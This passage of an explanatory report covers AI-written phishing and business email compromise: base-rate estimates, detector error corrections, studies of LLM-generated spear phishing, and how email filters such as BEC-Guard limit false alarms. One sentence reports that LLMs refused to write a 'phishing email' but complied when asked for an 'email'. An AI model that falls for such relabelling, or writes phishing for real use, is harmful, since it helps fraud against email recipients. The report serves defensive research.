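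true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 4,000 of 10,000 business email compromise (BEC) emails. It also flags 30% of emails from before ChatGPT and 90% of emails known to be AI-written. The share of the 10,000 written by AI is then (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or about 17%. That is 1,667 emails, of which the detector flagged 1,500. It also flagged 2,500 of the 8,333 human-written ones, for a total of 4,000.

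The table shows what the same 40% would mean for detectors with other error rates.

| False positive rate | Recall | True share when 40% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 64% |
| 5% | 90% | 41% |
| 20% | 90% | 29% |
| 30% | 90% | 17% |
| 40% | 90% | 0% |

Without the error rates, a flagged share of 40% is compatible with almost any true share of AI-generated text. When the detector is poor, the correction also magnifies small mistakes in the measured error rates. If the false positive rate in the worked example were 25% instead of 30%, the estimated share would be 23% instead of 17%. Researchers need to measure the error rates on the kind of text they are studying, because a detector that rarely misjudges student essays may often misjudge two-line emails.

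### Where the higher figures come from

VIPRE put the AI-generated share of BEC at 40% for the second quarter of 2024, nearly three times Hao and colleagues' estimate for a date almost a year later. SC Media's *AI-generated emails make up 40% of BEC lures, security firm says* (2024) reports that VIPRE got this figure by running a sample of BEC emails through several public AI-text detectors, including GPTZero, Quillbot, ZeroGPT, Sapling and Scribbr. The magazine asked how many emails were in the sample and received no reply.

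The estimate depends heavily on how VIPRE combined the tools' results. Suppose it counted an email as AI-written whenever any one of five tools flagged it, and each tool independently wrongly flagged 5% of human-written emails. The combined false positive rate would then be 23%, and with 90% recall the true share of AI-written emails would be about 26%. VIPRE also uses the term BEC broadly. If much of what it calls BEC is ordinary spam, its 40% should be compared with Hao and colleagues' figure for spam, and those two figures are not far apart.

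KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and email filters, reported in a press release that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed "exhibited some use of AI" (KnowBe4, 2025). The release included no method or error rate. The emails came from KnowBe4 Defend, which catches attacks that Microsoft's filter and other email gateways have missed, so the sample leaves out the crude attacks that those filters stop.

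"Some use of AI" can also mean much less than an email written by an LLM. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) connects AI with polymorphic campaigns, in which attackers send many nearly identical emails with small differences. KnowBe4 found signs of AI in 73.8% of all phishing emails in 2024 and in 90.9% of those with polymorphic features. Its examples include subject lines that end in random characters, which a few lines of ordinary code can generate. If the company treated such variation as a sign of AI, its figures include many emails that no LLM wrote.

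Others have since repeated both numbers without these details. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) covers a report by the software company Kaseya, which cites "industry research" that 83% of phishing emails and 40% of BEC attacks use AI. These are almost certainly KnowBe4's and VIPRE's estimates, so they add no new evidence. The article also puts annual losses to phishing at $70 billion, which is more than three times what the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2025 and is probably a mistake for $70 million.

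More recent measurements differ just as much. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026), published in April, describes 85.8% of phishing attacks in the previous six months as "AI driven". Baker and Cartier's *Phishing Trends Report* (2026) uses emails that got past filters and that employees reported to Hoxhunt, a security training company. Signs of AI appeared in less than 5% of these emails for most of 2025. The share was 4% in November, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Those three months fall within or close to KnowBe4's six, and both companies examined mail that had already passed other filters, so much of the gap probably comes from what each counts as AI.

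Hoxhunt's analysts looked for signs of LLM use in the email or on the page it linked to. They checked the page's code for labels such as "Main Content", which LLMs often leave there and readers don't see. They also looked for emojis beside the requested action, buttons with rounded corners, boxes with a thick left border and polished grammar. An LLM-written email in plain text would show few of these signs, and a human designer might well use rounded buttons. The analysts could estimate a false positive rate by looking for the same signs in phishing emails sent before ChatGPT's release, as Hao and colleagues did with text.

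Baker and Cartier describe the emails as mass campaigns built on generic templates. If every copy counts separately, a few large campaigns could greatly change the share, so the jump in December may not mean that many more criminals took up AI that month. The sample for November was also smaller than the other two.

### What AI authorship is worth as evidence

To judge how well AI authorship indicates fraud, we also need to know how much honest email is written with AI. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), which the email security company later updated, gives a rough idea. Mimecast trained a detector on about 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 that it had generated with five LLMs. It ran the detector on 2,000 emails a month, benign and malicious together, from January 2022 to March 2025. The detector never classed more than about 10% of a month's emails as AI-written.

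If AI wrote 10% of honest emails and 14% of BEC emails, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4. Knowing for certain that AI had written an email would then raise the chance that it was a BEC attack from one in 50,000 to about one in 36,000. If AI wrote only 5% of honest emails, the chance would be about one in 18,000. These numbers are crude, because they combine two companies' mail and two different detectors, and Mimecast's sample included some malicious emails. But AI authorship would be weak evidence of BEC even if both shares were off by a factor of two or three.

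### Phone calls

Good base rates are harder to find for phone calls than for email. Companies that sell voice detectors supply most of the figures on fraudulent and synthetic voices in contact centres, and they have an interest in reporting large numbers. Workplace security vendors tend to publish percentages of attacks, which exclude legitimate calls.

KnowBe4's 2026 report puts deepfakes at just under 5% of call-based attacks over Microsoft Teams. In 65% of those deepfake attacks, the criminals played a fixed audio clip. In an October 2025 press release, KnowBe4 said it had found AI-generated voices on 77% of callback numbers, the phone numbers that some phishing emails ask people to ring. The two figures are compatible because a voice on a fake support line can be synthetic without imitating anyone the victim knows.

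Hoxhunt's *Threat Intelligence Report* describes voice and video deepfakes as only "a fraction" of the threats that got past filters and reached employees in 2025. But its data are emails that users reported, so they would not include fraud attempted only by phone.

To calculate a base rate from the share of attacks that use deepfakes, we also need the share of all calls that are attacks. If that were one in 1,000, as in the example from Ho, Khushu and Raza, and 5% of attacks used a deepfake, one call in 20,000 would be a deepfake. The rate on a bank's customer line could be quite different, because a criminal with stolen account details needs a cloned voice only if the bank's software or staff would recognise the customer's real one. Some honest callers also use synthetic voices, such as people who cannot speak and type into speech software, so the share of calls with synthetic voices would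 overstate the share with cloned voices.

A contact centre could measure its own rate of deepfake calls by investigating a random sample. If one call in 20,000 were a deepfake, a sample of 10,000 calls would probably contain none, and the centre would have to check about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

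## Is AI-written fraud harder to detect?

AI-written fraud is harder to detect for filters that judge an email mainly by its wording, but less of a problem for filters that also check who sent the email and where its links lead. In one comparison, nine of ten phishing detectors did worse on text written by large language models (LLMs) than on text written by people. But one LLM tested as a filter flagged all 301 AI-written attacks, and the only attacks it missed were ordinary ones.

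### What fluent text removes and what it leaves

Spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar used to give many phishing emails away, but scammers can use an LLM to avoid both. An LLM can also write a different version of a mass email for every recipient, for a few cents each, so a filter that has recognised one version can't block the rest just by looking for copies.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 papers on LLM-written phishing and found that it also differs from human-written phishing in subtler ways. It contains more verbs and pronouns but fewer numbers and less punctuation, and its vocabulary and sentence lengths are closer to those of ordinary business mail.

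Other clues do not depend on the writing. The email to Joe Barnes came from acrne.com, and using a chatbot to polish the text would not have changed that address. The company could still have seen from its records that Jane Smith did not normally use it. If the criminal had forged the real acme.com address, the message might have failed authentication, which checks whether a server is allowed to send mail for a domain. A link in a phishing email still has to lead to a site that the criminal controls, and the criminal eventually has to ask for money, a password or some other favour.

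The request is the weakest of these clues, because honest people also ask for payments and send links. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), most LLMs refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". The researchers point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

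### Polish, personal detail and clicks

Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, most of them recruited through universities, who had agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. The control group received a message adapted from ordinary spam. For the second group, the researchers used established persuasion techniques to write an email offering a place on a research project. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email from the results. The fourth group received emails made in the same way, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

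In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for the expert email, 54% for the fully automated AI emails and 56% for the AI emails with human corrections. Each group had only about 25 members, so the true rate for the fully automated emails could be from about 35% to 71%. The AI emails were also both better written and far more personal than the adapted spam sent to the control group, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two differences.

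A much larger experiment separates the effect of better prose from that of personalisation. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether a person or an LLM had written them. The rate rose to 10.0% when an LLM added personal details from the web, and to 24.2% when people personalised the emails by hand. Better prose alone therefore did not raise the click rate. AI makes phishing more effective mainly by reducing the time needed for personal research. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write one personalised email by hand.

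When Heiding and colleagues asked participants what had seemed suspicious about the emails, they most often named the sender rather than the wording, because the emails came from domains bought for the study.

### Is AI authorship a warning sign?

If fraudulent emails no longer contain mistakes, a filter might look for signs of AI writing instead. As the previous section showed, this helps only if AI writes a larger share of fraudulent mail than of legitimate mail, and the opposite may be true. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails in April 2025. If AI wrote 20% of legitimate mail, the likelihood ratio would be 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.7. Learning that AI wrote an email would then lower the chance that it is a BEC attack from one in 50,000 to about one in 71,000.

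The 20% is an assumption, and the result depends on it:

| Share of legitimate mail written by AI | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an AI-written email is a BEC attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.5 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 14% | 1.0 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 1 in 143,000 |

Apart from Mimecast's rough figure of at most 10%, which covered both honest and malicious emails, the available measurements concern other kinds of commercial writing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on product listings from the online marketplace Etsy. The detector flagged none of the 2,295 listings from before ChatGPT's release as mostly AI-written, and less than 4% of the 2,256 later ones. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) cites an estimate of 10.9% for articles on the blogs of 246 large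 American companies, but adds that this may be too high because detectors can mistake human writing lightly polished by AI for AI-written text.

Office workers use AI for email. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a Microsoft survey in which 64% of people using the company's Copilot assistant said it reduced the time they spent on email. It also cites an experiment at 66 firms in which an AI tool saved people about two hours of email work a week. Neither figure measures the share of messages that AI wrote, because an assistant can also save time by summarising incoming mail.

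The uncertainty matters little for filtering because, even in the first row of the table, AI authorship multiplies the odds of fraud by only 3.5.

These figures also assume that the filter identifies AI-written emails without error. In the 20% scenario, a detector that recognises 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 16.9% of the BEC emails and 22% of the legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.77, even closer to 1, where a flag carries no information. Real detectors may do worse on business mail, because many invoices and payment reminders are formulaic. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often flag formulaic human writing.

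Human readers are no better at recognising AI-written text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, participants identified truthful AI-written texts as AI-written only 44.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge both how suspicious an email was and how likely AI was to have written it. It was better at judging suspicion, which is also the more useful task.

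### How detectors cope with rewritten phishing

Chen and colleagues tested ten existing phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on public collections of emails written by people and by LLMs. They did not retrain the detectors, and scored each one with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and true and false negatives into one number. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

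Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the LLM-written collections. The table shows five of them. Its last two columns cover two ways of rewriting existing phishing messages, one that mainly replaces words with synonyms and another that lets an LLM rephrase the message freely.

| Detector | Human-written | LLM-written overall | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
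| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The human and LLM-written emails came from different collections and may have differed in ways other than authorship, so the first two columns don't prove that AI authorship caused the drop. The coefficient also changes with the share of phishing in a test set, so small differences in it mean little.

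The rewriting tests are better controlled because they started from the same 1,600 phishing messages. After free rewriting, ScamLLM performed no better than chance and SecureNet performed much worse, but synonym replacement barely affected SecureNet. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, had more trouble with synonyms, scoring 0.23 after synonym replacement, compared with 0.42 after free rewriting and 0.43 after rewriting by fixed rules. A detector's performance on one kind of rewriting is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

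The choice of LLM mattered just as much. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to six models and ran the detectors on the resulting messages. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, caught only 7.4% of the messages written by DeepSeek, while a detector based on writing style caught 87.8%.

Researchers at Teesside University built the style detector, which uses 47 features such as commands ("click", "verify"), pronouns and sentence complexity. It was 96% accurate in their own test, described in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*. But in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, its coefficient on the DeepSeek emails was only 0.20, so it probably caught so many of them by flagging a large share of the honest emails too. On freely rewritten phishing, its coefficient was practically zero.

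Chen and colleagues also compared the freely rewritten emails that the two best detectors missed with those they caught. The missed emails were much less likely to mention a login or account (by 36 to 38 percentage points) or to ask for information outright (by 31 to 39 points), and they contained fewer urgent phrases. A rewritten email can still be designed to steal a password without using the words that a detector has learned to associate with password theft. A conversational tone made no significant difference when the researchers compared the emails that one detector caught and the other missed.

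AI also changes legitimate email. In the human-written collections, phishing used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity more than legitimate mail did. This difference nearly disappeared in the LLM-written collections. The phishing had become more persuasive, but for most combinations of techniques the legitimate mail had changed even more. A filter that treats a persuasive tone as suspicious would therefore raise more false alarms as honest people start using chatbots, even if criminals changed nothing.

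### Large language models as filters

An LLM might be a better filter than older detectors because it can interpret a request that avoids the usual wording of fraud. Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 381 emails. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o each email's sender address, subject and text, and had the models rate how suspicious the email was from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as an alarm.

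| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent to participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented recipients | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Expert-written phishing | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, a recall of 97.25%, and raised no false alarms. It caught every AI-written phishing email, and the ten it missed were ordinary ones, some of which may have dated from 2007. Given the same emails and the same question, GPT-4o was much worse at detecting AI-written phishing than ordinary phishing, and missed more than four in five of the AI-written attacks.

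The result for false alarms is based on only 18 legitimate emails. By the equation behind the rule of three, the actual false positive rate could still be about 15%, or 150,000 false alarms per million emails. If 20 of those million emails were attacks, as few as one alarm in 8,000 would be real. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of legitimate emails limits what they can claim about general email filtering. They still describe the technology as ready for organisations to use, but a test of this size cannot support that claim.

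Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used far more emails in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*. They took 3,300 real messages and had an LLM write six new versions of each, for a total of 23,100 emails. Then they asked two models to sort the emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Rewriting lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-72B. It did not lower the accuracy of Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was up to two percentage points more accurate on the rewritten emails than on the originals.

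The researchers also tested the models with and without information beyond the text. Given only the subject and body, Gemini labelled 398 valid emails as phishing and 33 phishing emails as valid. When it was also given the sender, links and attachment names, these errors fell to 215 and 13. Qwen, which was much less likely to label an email as phishing, labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid from the text alone and 882 with the extra information.

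These gains may be larger than a company would see. Many of the original emails lacked links or attachment names, so the researchers had an LLM invent them. The LLM could use companies' real domains in legitimate emails but had to use lookalike or made-up domains in phishing emails. The added details therefore made phishing easier to identify than it is in real mail, where criminals also write from hijacked accounts and honest suppliers use unfamiliar domains.

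A filter also has to give consistent answers, because a fixed threshold is of little use if the same email scores 40 on one run and 70 on the next. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, published by the security training organisation SANS, Bartell (2026) put 2,000 human-written emails through ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini six times each, with the same prompts. ChatGPT processed every email, but its scores and categories varied widely between runs. Copilot was accurate and reliable on the emails it processed, but it did not process them all. Gemini often returned incomplete or malformed answers. Bartell used the public versions without tuning. A company that built its own filter could at least force the model to answer in a fixed format, as Heiding and colleagues did.

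Some LLM filters report a probability with each verdict. This helps only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the emails rated "80% likely to be phishing" are phishing. Malik and colleagues checked the calibration of Jev and three LLMs in the comparison described earlier and found that the stated probabilities were off by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. The four systems scored between 0.17 and 0.23, where 0 is perfect and a program that always answered "50%" would score 0.25.

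The models received only the sender, the subject line and a few summary fields for each email, without the message text. One of those fields was the number of spelling errors, the clue that AI removes. Malik and colleagues also ran each model only once, so they could not measure the inconsistency that Bartell found.

Even if the ratings were perfectly calibrated on their test set, where 49% of the emails were phishing, they would not be calibrated for mail with a different share of attacks. A 90% rating on the test set corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9. If only one email in 50,000 were an attack, an email with the same evidence would have about a one in 5,400 chance of being one. A company that quarantined every email rated above 90% would therefore be relying on ratings that don't match the risk in its own mail.

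Cost is another obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimated that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They calculated that screening with GPT-5 would pay for itself if at least 0.69% of emails were phishing, or 0.05% under their most favourable assumption about how often a click leads to a loss. Both thresholds are far above one in 50,000 (0.002%). But the calculation assumes a loss of $136 per successful attack, while the average BEC complaint to the FBI involved about $123,000. A company worried mainly about BEC could reasonably pay for screening at a much lower base rate.

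### Does fluency defeat working filters?

The Teesside researchers also tested commercial filters by sending 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to accounts at three large email providers. Gmail let 86% through, Outlook 96%, and Yahoo 10%. But Yahoo also flagged between 58% and 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, while Outlook let all of them through.

Dividing Yahoo's two rates gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4 to 1.6, so an alarm from Yahoo was very weak evidence that one of these AI-written emails was fraudulent. The filter may have reacted to the AI style, or to something else that the fraudulent and honest emails had in common, such as a sender with no history. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show that AI made the attacks harder to catch, because it did not include human-written phishing sent in the same way. Teesside University itself warns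 that the sample was small and that GPT-4 was the only model used.

Heiding and colleagues found some evidence that an email's wording affects whether live spam filters block it. In a pilot, participants' ordinary spam filters blocked several older phishing texts, listing the content as the reason, but blocked none of the AI-written emails. However, the researchers had bought new domains for the study and exchanged harmless messages to give them a normal-looking history. They sent the emails in batches of ten, with links that led only to a survey, so a filter that checked the domain and the link would have found nothing malicious. The result shows that AI-written text can pass a content check, but a real phishing email would also have to get its link past the filter.

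The claim that fluent text defeats filters is therefore too strong. But because fraud is so rare, losing even one clue can greatly increase the number of false alarms for each real one. Suppose, for illustration, that a lookalike address multiplies the odds of fraud by 500, and that urgent, clumsy wording multiplies them by 20. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 10,000. In mail with one attack in 50,000, the odds of fraud are then 1 to 5, so about one alarm in six is real. If a chatbot removes the second clue, the address is as informative as before, but the odds drop to 1 to 100, which means about 100 false alarms for every real one.

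How much this hurts detection depends on the filter's design. In Cisco's weighted sum, a strong signal from the sender's history can make up for a missing clue in the text. Barracuda's cascade is more vulnerable because it raises an alarm only if both the header and the text look suspicious. An email from a lookalike address would get past it if an LLM made the request sound routine enough to pass the second classifier.

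## How do working email filters keep false alarms low?

Working email filters keep false alarms low by requiring several suspicious features in the same email before raising an alarm, and by comparing each email with the company's past mail. The best-documented example, from 2019, raised about one false alarm per 2.7 million emails, and 98% of its alarms were real. Today's filter vendors claim similar or better results but publish little evidence for checking their false positive rates. Their recall figures are also uncertain because nobody can count undetected attacks.

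### Two stages that multiply the odds

Barracuda's BEC-Guard is the cascade described earlier, in which a content stage checks only the emails that a header stage has flagged. Cidon and colleagues evaluated it on 200 million emails from several hundred organisations, in which they had found 4,221 BEC attacks. They trained the classifiers on a random half of this data and tested them on the other half, which would have held about 100 million emails and 2,110 attacks, or one in 47,000.

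The header stage alone had a recall of 100%, a precision of 11.7% and a false positive rate of one in 6,300. Adding the content stage raised precision to 98.2% and lowered recall to 96.9%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of emails.

| | Attacks | Legitimate emails | Odds of an attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mail in the test half | 2,110 | 100 million | 1 to 47,400 | – |
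| Flagged by the header stage | 2,110 | 15,900 | 1 to 7.5 | 11.7% |
| Flagged by both stages | 2,045 | 37 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that an email is an attack by the stage's likelihood ratio. The header stage's ratio is 1 ÷ (1/6,300), or 6,300. The content stage flags 96.9% of the attacks that reach it and 37 of the 15,900 legitimate emails, or one in 430, so its ratio is a little over 400. A single classifier would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 million to get the same result.

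The content stage can also use clues that would be too weak for ordinary mail. Many honest emails link to small or recently registered websites, so a filter that flagged every such link would raise far too many false alarms. The same link is much stronger evidence of fraud in an email that already appears to impersonate an employee.

A cascade lowers recall because it catches an attack only if every stage flags it. Two stages that each catch 90% of the attacks that reach them would together catch only 81%. BEC-Guard loses little recall because its header stage missed none of the known attacks.

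A company that cares more about recall can run the header stage alone, as Cidon and colleagues suggest. In their imaginary company with a million emails a day, staff would then check about 160 false alarms and 21 real attacks each day.

### When both stages make the same mistake

The multiplication works only if the second stage's error rates are measured on mail that the first stage has flagged. If a designer tests a content classifier on ordinary mail and finds that it wrongly flags one email in 430, multiplying this by the header stage's one in 6,300 predicts one false alarm in 2.7 million emails. But the honest emails that reach the second stage are more likely than ordinary mail to sound urgent, because a manager who writes from a private account may be travelling and in a hurry. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 20 of these honest emails, the test half would produce about 800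 false alarms instead of 37, and precision would be 72%. If it flagged all of them, precision would be 11%, slightly worse than without a second stage.

Cidon and colleagues measured the second stage on mail that had passed through the first, so their results already include any shared mistakes. In some of their false alarms, one innocent cause set off both stages. Former employees write from private addresses and often ask for tax forms or other personal information. The researchers planned to add a check for whether the person had stopped sending mail from the company account.

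To choose legitimate emails for training the header classifier, the researchers sorted them into 85 clusters with similar header features and drew examples from each cluster in proportion to its size. A purely random sample would contain few notifications from services that send mail in employees' names, and the classifier would then mistake those notifications for attacks.

The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal for links. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, both caught 96% of attacks. But logistic regression raised about 66 times as many false alarms, so its precision was only 33%, compared with 97% for the random forest. For the text classifier, five algorithms gave nearly the same results.

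### The published false positive rate is probably too low

Cidon and colleagues report a combined false positive rate of one in about 5.3 million emails, which does not fit their other figures. A precision of 98.2% on the roughly 2,110 attacks in the test half implies about 37 false alarms among that half's 100 million emails, or one in 2.7 million. Getting the published rate requires dividing the 37 false alarms by all 200 million emails, including the half used for training. The header stage's rate of one in 6,300 does fit 100 million emails.

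The paper's two content classifiers also had low false alarm rates individually. The text classifier wrongly flagged 0.000023% of emails and the link classifier 0.000013%. If no email set off both, together they wrongly flagged about one email in 2.8 million.

The difference matters little in practice. The imaginary company would get a false alarm about every three days instead of every five, and both rates meet the design goal of less than one in a million.

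### A fixed number of alarms a day

The spearphishing detector at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory instead limits how many alarms it raises. Ho and colleagues asked the security team how many it could comfortably handle, and the team said ten a day. Their detector ranks events by how suspicious they are and reports the top of the list, so nobody has to choose a threshold for each clue in advance.

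The researchers first showed why checking for unusual headers alone would not work. Flagging every new sender name that never became a regular correspondent would have raised more than 1.1 million alarms in the laboratory's 372.5 million emails. Flagging frequent senders whenever they used a new address would have raised about 1.3 million.

The detector therefore considers only emails in which someone has clicked a link, and combines clues about the link with clues about the sender. It counts how often employees had visited the linked site before the email arrived and how many days earlier the first visit was. The sender clues depend on the type of impersonation. If the email uses a familiar name, the detector counts the earlier days on which that name appeared with that address, and checks how regularly mail arrives under that name. If the sender is new, it checks how often the name and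 the address have each appeared. For mail from an employee's own account, it checks whether the employee or any colleague had logged in from the same city before.

The detector ranks events by comparing each one with all the others. An event scores a point for every other event that it matches or exceeds in suspiciousness on all the clues. For example, if a remote employee logs in from a city where she has logged in hundreds of times but no colleague ever has, the email she then sends scores few points, because it looks suspicious on one clue and harmless on the other. An email sent after a login from a city new to both her and her colleagues would score many.

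Ranking events at the end of the month would find attacks too late, so the detector stores the most suspicious events of the past 30 days, ten for each day. It raises an alarm when a new click is at least as suspicious as one of these. The number of alarms therefore varies from day to day. On 100 randomly chosen days, the median was seven, and 80% of the days had ten or fewer.

The detector found 17 of 19 known attacks. Ho and colleagues then gave three standard methods for finding unusual events the same clues and daily limit on alarms, and none found more than four. To match the detector's 17, the best of them would have needed 91 alarms a day and the worst 2,455. These methods treat any extreme value as suspicious, even a reassuring one such as an unusually large number of earlier logins. They also wasted alarms on events that were odd in only one respect.

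A budget limits the work but doesn't guarantee precision. The 19 attacks were spread over 1,232 days, about one every two months. At seven to ten alarms a day, even a perfect ranking would produce hundreds of false alarms for each real one. Cidon and colleagues put the detector's precision at 0.2%, or one real attack in 500 alarms. The laboratory could tolerate this because checking was quick. Analysts dismissed 98% of the alarms in about two seconds each, after reading the subject, sender and link, and spent about 30 seconds on each of the rest. A month's alarms took one analyst less than 15 minutes.

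The method also needs a lot of data. It found the same attacks with three months of past records as with six, but with only one month it missed another attack and the median rose to 18 alarms a day. The laboratory's network monitor could not read encrypted web traffic, so the detector missed phishing pages that used encryption. Most websites now use encryption, so a company copying the design would have to record clicks another way, such as with software on employees' computers.

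### Phishing from hijacked accounts

An attacker who has taken over an employee's account can write from the correct address, so BEC-Guard's header stage has no false address to detect. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* describes a detector for this kind of attack. Several of the people who worked on BEC-Guard and the Berkeley detector also helped build this one. The detector uses only a company's past email, so companies without network records like the laboratory's can use it.

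The most important clue is how obscure the linked websites are, judged by a public ranking of the million most popular domains. The second is the number of recipients, because 95% of the hijacked accounts in the training data had sent phishing emails to at least 25 people. The detector also checks whether the recipients resemble any group that employees wrote to in the previous month, and whether the text contains any of about 150 phrases common in phishing. The phrases contributed only 6% of the model's total weight, so more fluent text would not affect most of the clues the detector uses.

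The team trained the detector on older emails and tested it on 87.4 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between July and October 2018. The detector raised one alarm for each combination of sender and subject line, so a hundred copies of the same phishing email would count as one incident. It caught 96 of 110 known incidents and raised 316 false alarms, or 3.6 per million emails.

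An average company would therefore have had fewer than four false alarms in four months. But 44 of the 92 organisations had none, while three had 44, 66 and 83, which together made up about three fifths of the total. A company whose staff often send unusual links to large groups could have many more false alarms than the published average suggests.

| | BEC-Guard | Berkeley detector | Hijacked-account detector |
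|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 1 in 47,000 emails | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 795,000 |
| False alarms per million emails | 0.4 | about 40 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 98.2% | 0.2% | 23.3% |
| Reported recall | 96.9% | 89% | 87.3% |

The detectors differ in precision partly because some kinds of attack are rarer than others. Even with BEC-Guard's recall and corrected false positive rate, the hijacked-account detector would have had a precision of only about 76%. Quarantining mail without review, as BEC-Guard does, may therefore be practical for one kind of fraud but not for a rarer one.

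### The attacks that nobody found

Each recall figure in the table is a share of known attacks, and the way researchers found those attacks can make a detector look better than it is. For BEC-Guard, Cidon and colleagues used database queries to find possible attacks, then checked them by hand. The queries selected emails that paired an employee's name with a non-company sender or reply-to address, and that came from an address used to impersonate that employee no more than 100 times. The researchers counted all other emails as legitimate. The header classifier looks for much the same features as the queries, so its 100% recall mainly shows that it flags the attacks they had already found.

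To learn about attacks outside this definition, the researchers examined five organisations that had reported a miss, each during the month of its report. BEC-Guard had caught 60 attacks, and the organisations had reported five others. The content stage had judged the text of two of the five harmless. Two more impersonated someone outside the company, such as a supplier, and one used a generic sender name like "Accountant", which BEC-Guard was not designed to detect. This gives a rough recall of 92%. Choosing organisations that had reported a miss biases the figure downwards, and leaving out unreported misses biases it upwards.

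The test on hijacked accounts allows a better check because employees and the detector both looked for the same attacks. Employees reported 61 incidents, and the detector caught 47 of them, or 77%. The published recall of 87.3% is higher because it also counts 49 incidents that only the detector found.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and it can also give an estimate of total incidents here. If the detector caught 77% of all incidents, not just reported ones, its 96 catches would mean there were about 125 in total, 15 more than anybody found. This assumes that reported attacks are no more or less likely to be detected than others, which is doubtful because a convincing email to two or three people is hard for both employees and the detector to notice. The true total is therefore probably higher. Some of the misses were malicious attachments, which the detector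 ignores by design, so its recall for phishing links alone would be above 77%.

Ho and colleagues had less information about which attacks had occurred. They compiled their list of 19 attacks from the laboratory's incident records and 15,521 alarms raised by earlier versions of the same detector. The list therefore omits any attack that every version missed and no employee reported.

Checking a random sample of delivered emails would avoid these biases, but if a filter misses one attack in every five million messages, staff would have to read about 15 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting artificial attacks would take less work, but Ho and colleagues decided against it because nobody knew how real attacks would appear in the clues their detector used. A more practical method is to search old mail again after someone reports a new kind of attack, which BEC-Guard can do because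 it has access to customers' stored mail.

### What companies claim today

Recent figures from email providers and security companies mostly measure recall. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. It gives no false positive rate and does not explain how Google counts the attempts that get through.

Proofpoint, a company that sells email filters, gives both kinds of error in *Seeing the Full Picture*. It reports fewer than one false positive in 30 million messages, roughly one false negative in five million, and a detection rate of 99.999%. The false negative figure sounds like an almost perfect recall, but it is a share of all messages, most of which are harmless. What it means for recall depends on how many of the five million messages are attacks:

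| Share of messages that are attacks | Attacks in 5 million messages | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 20% |

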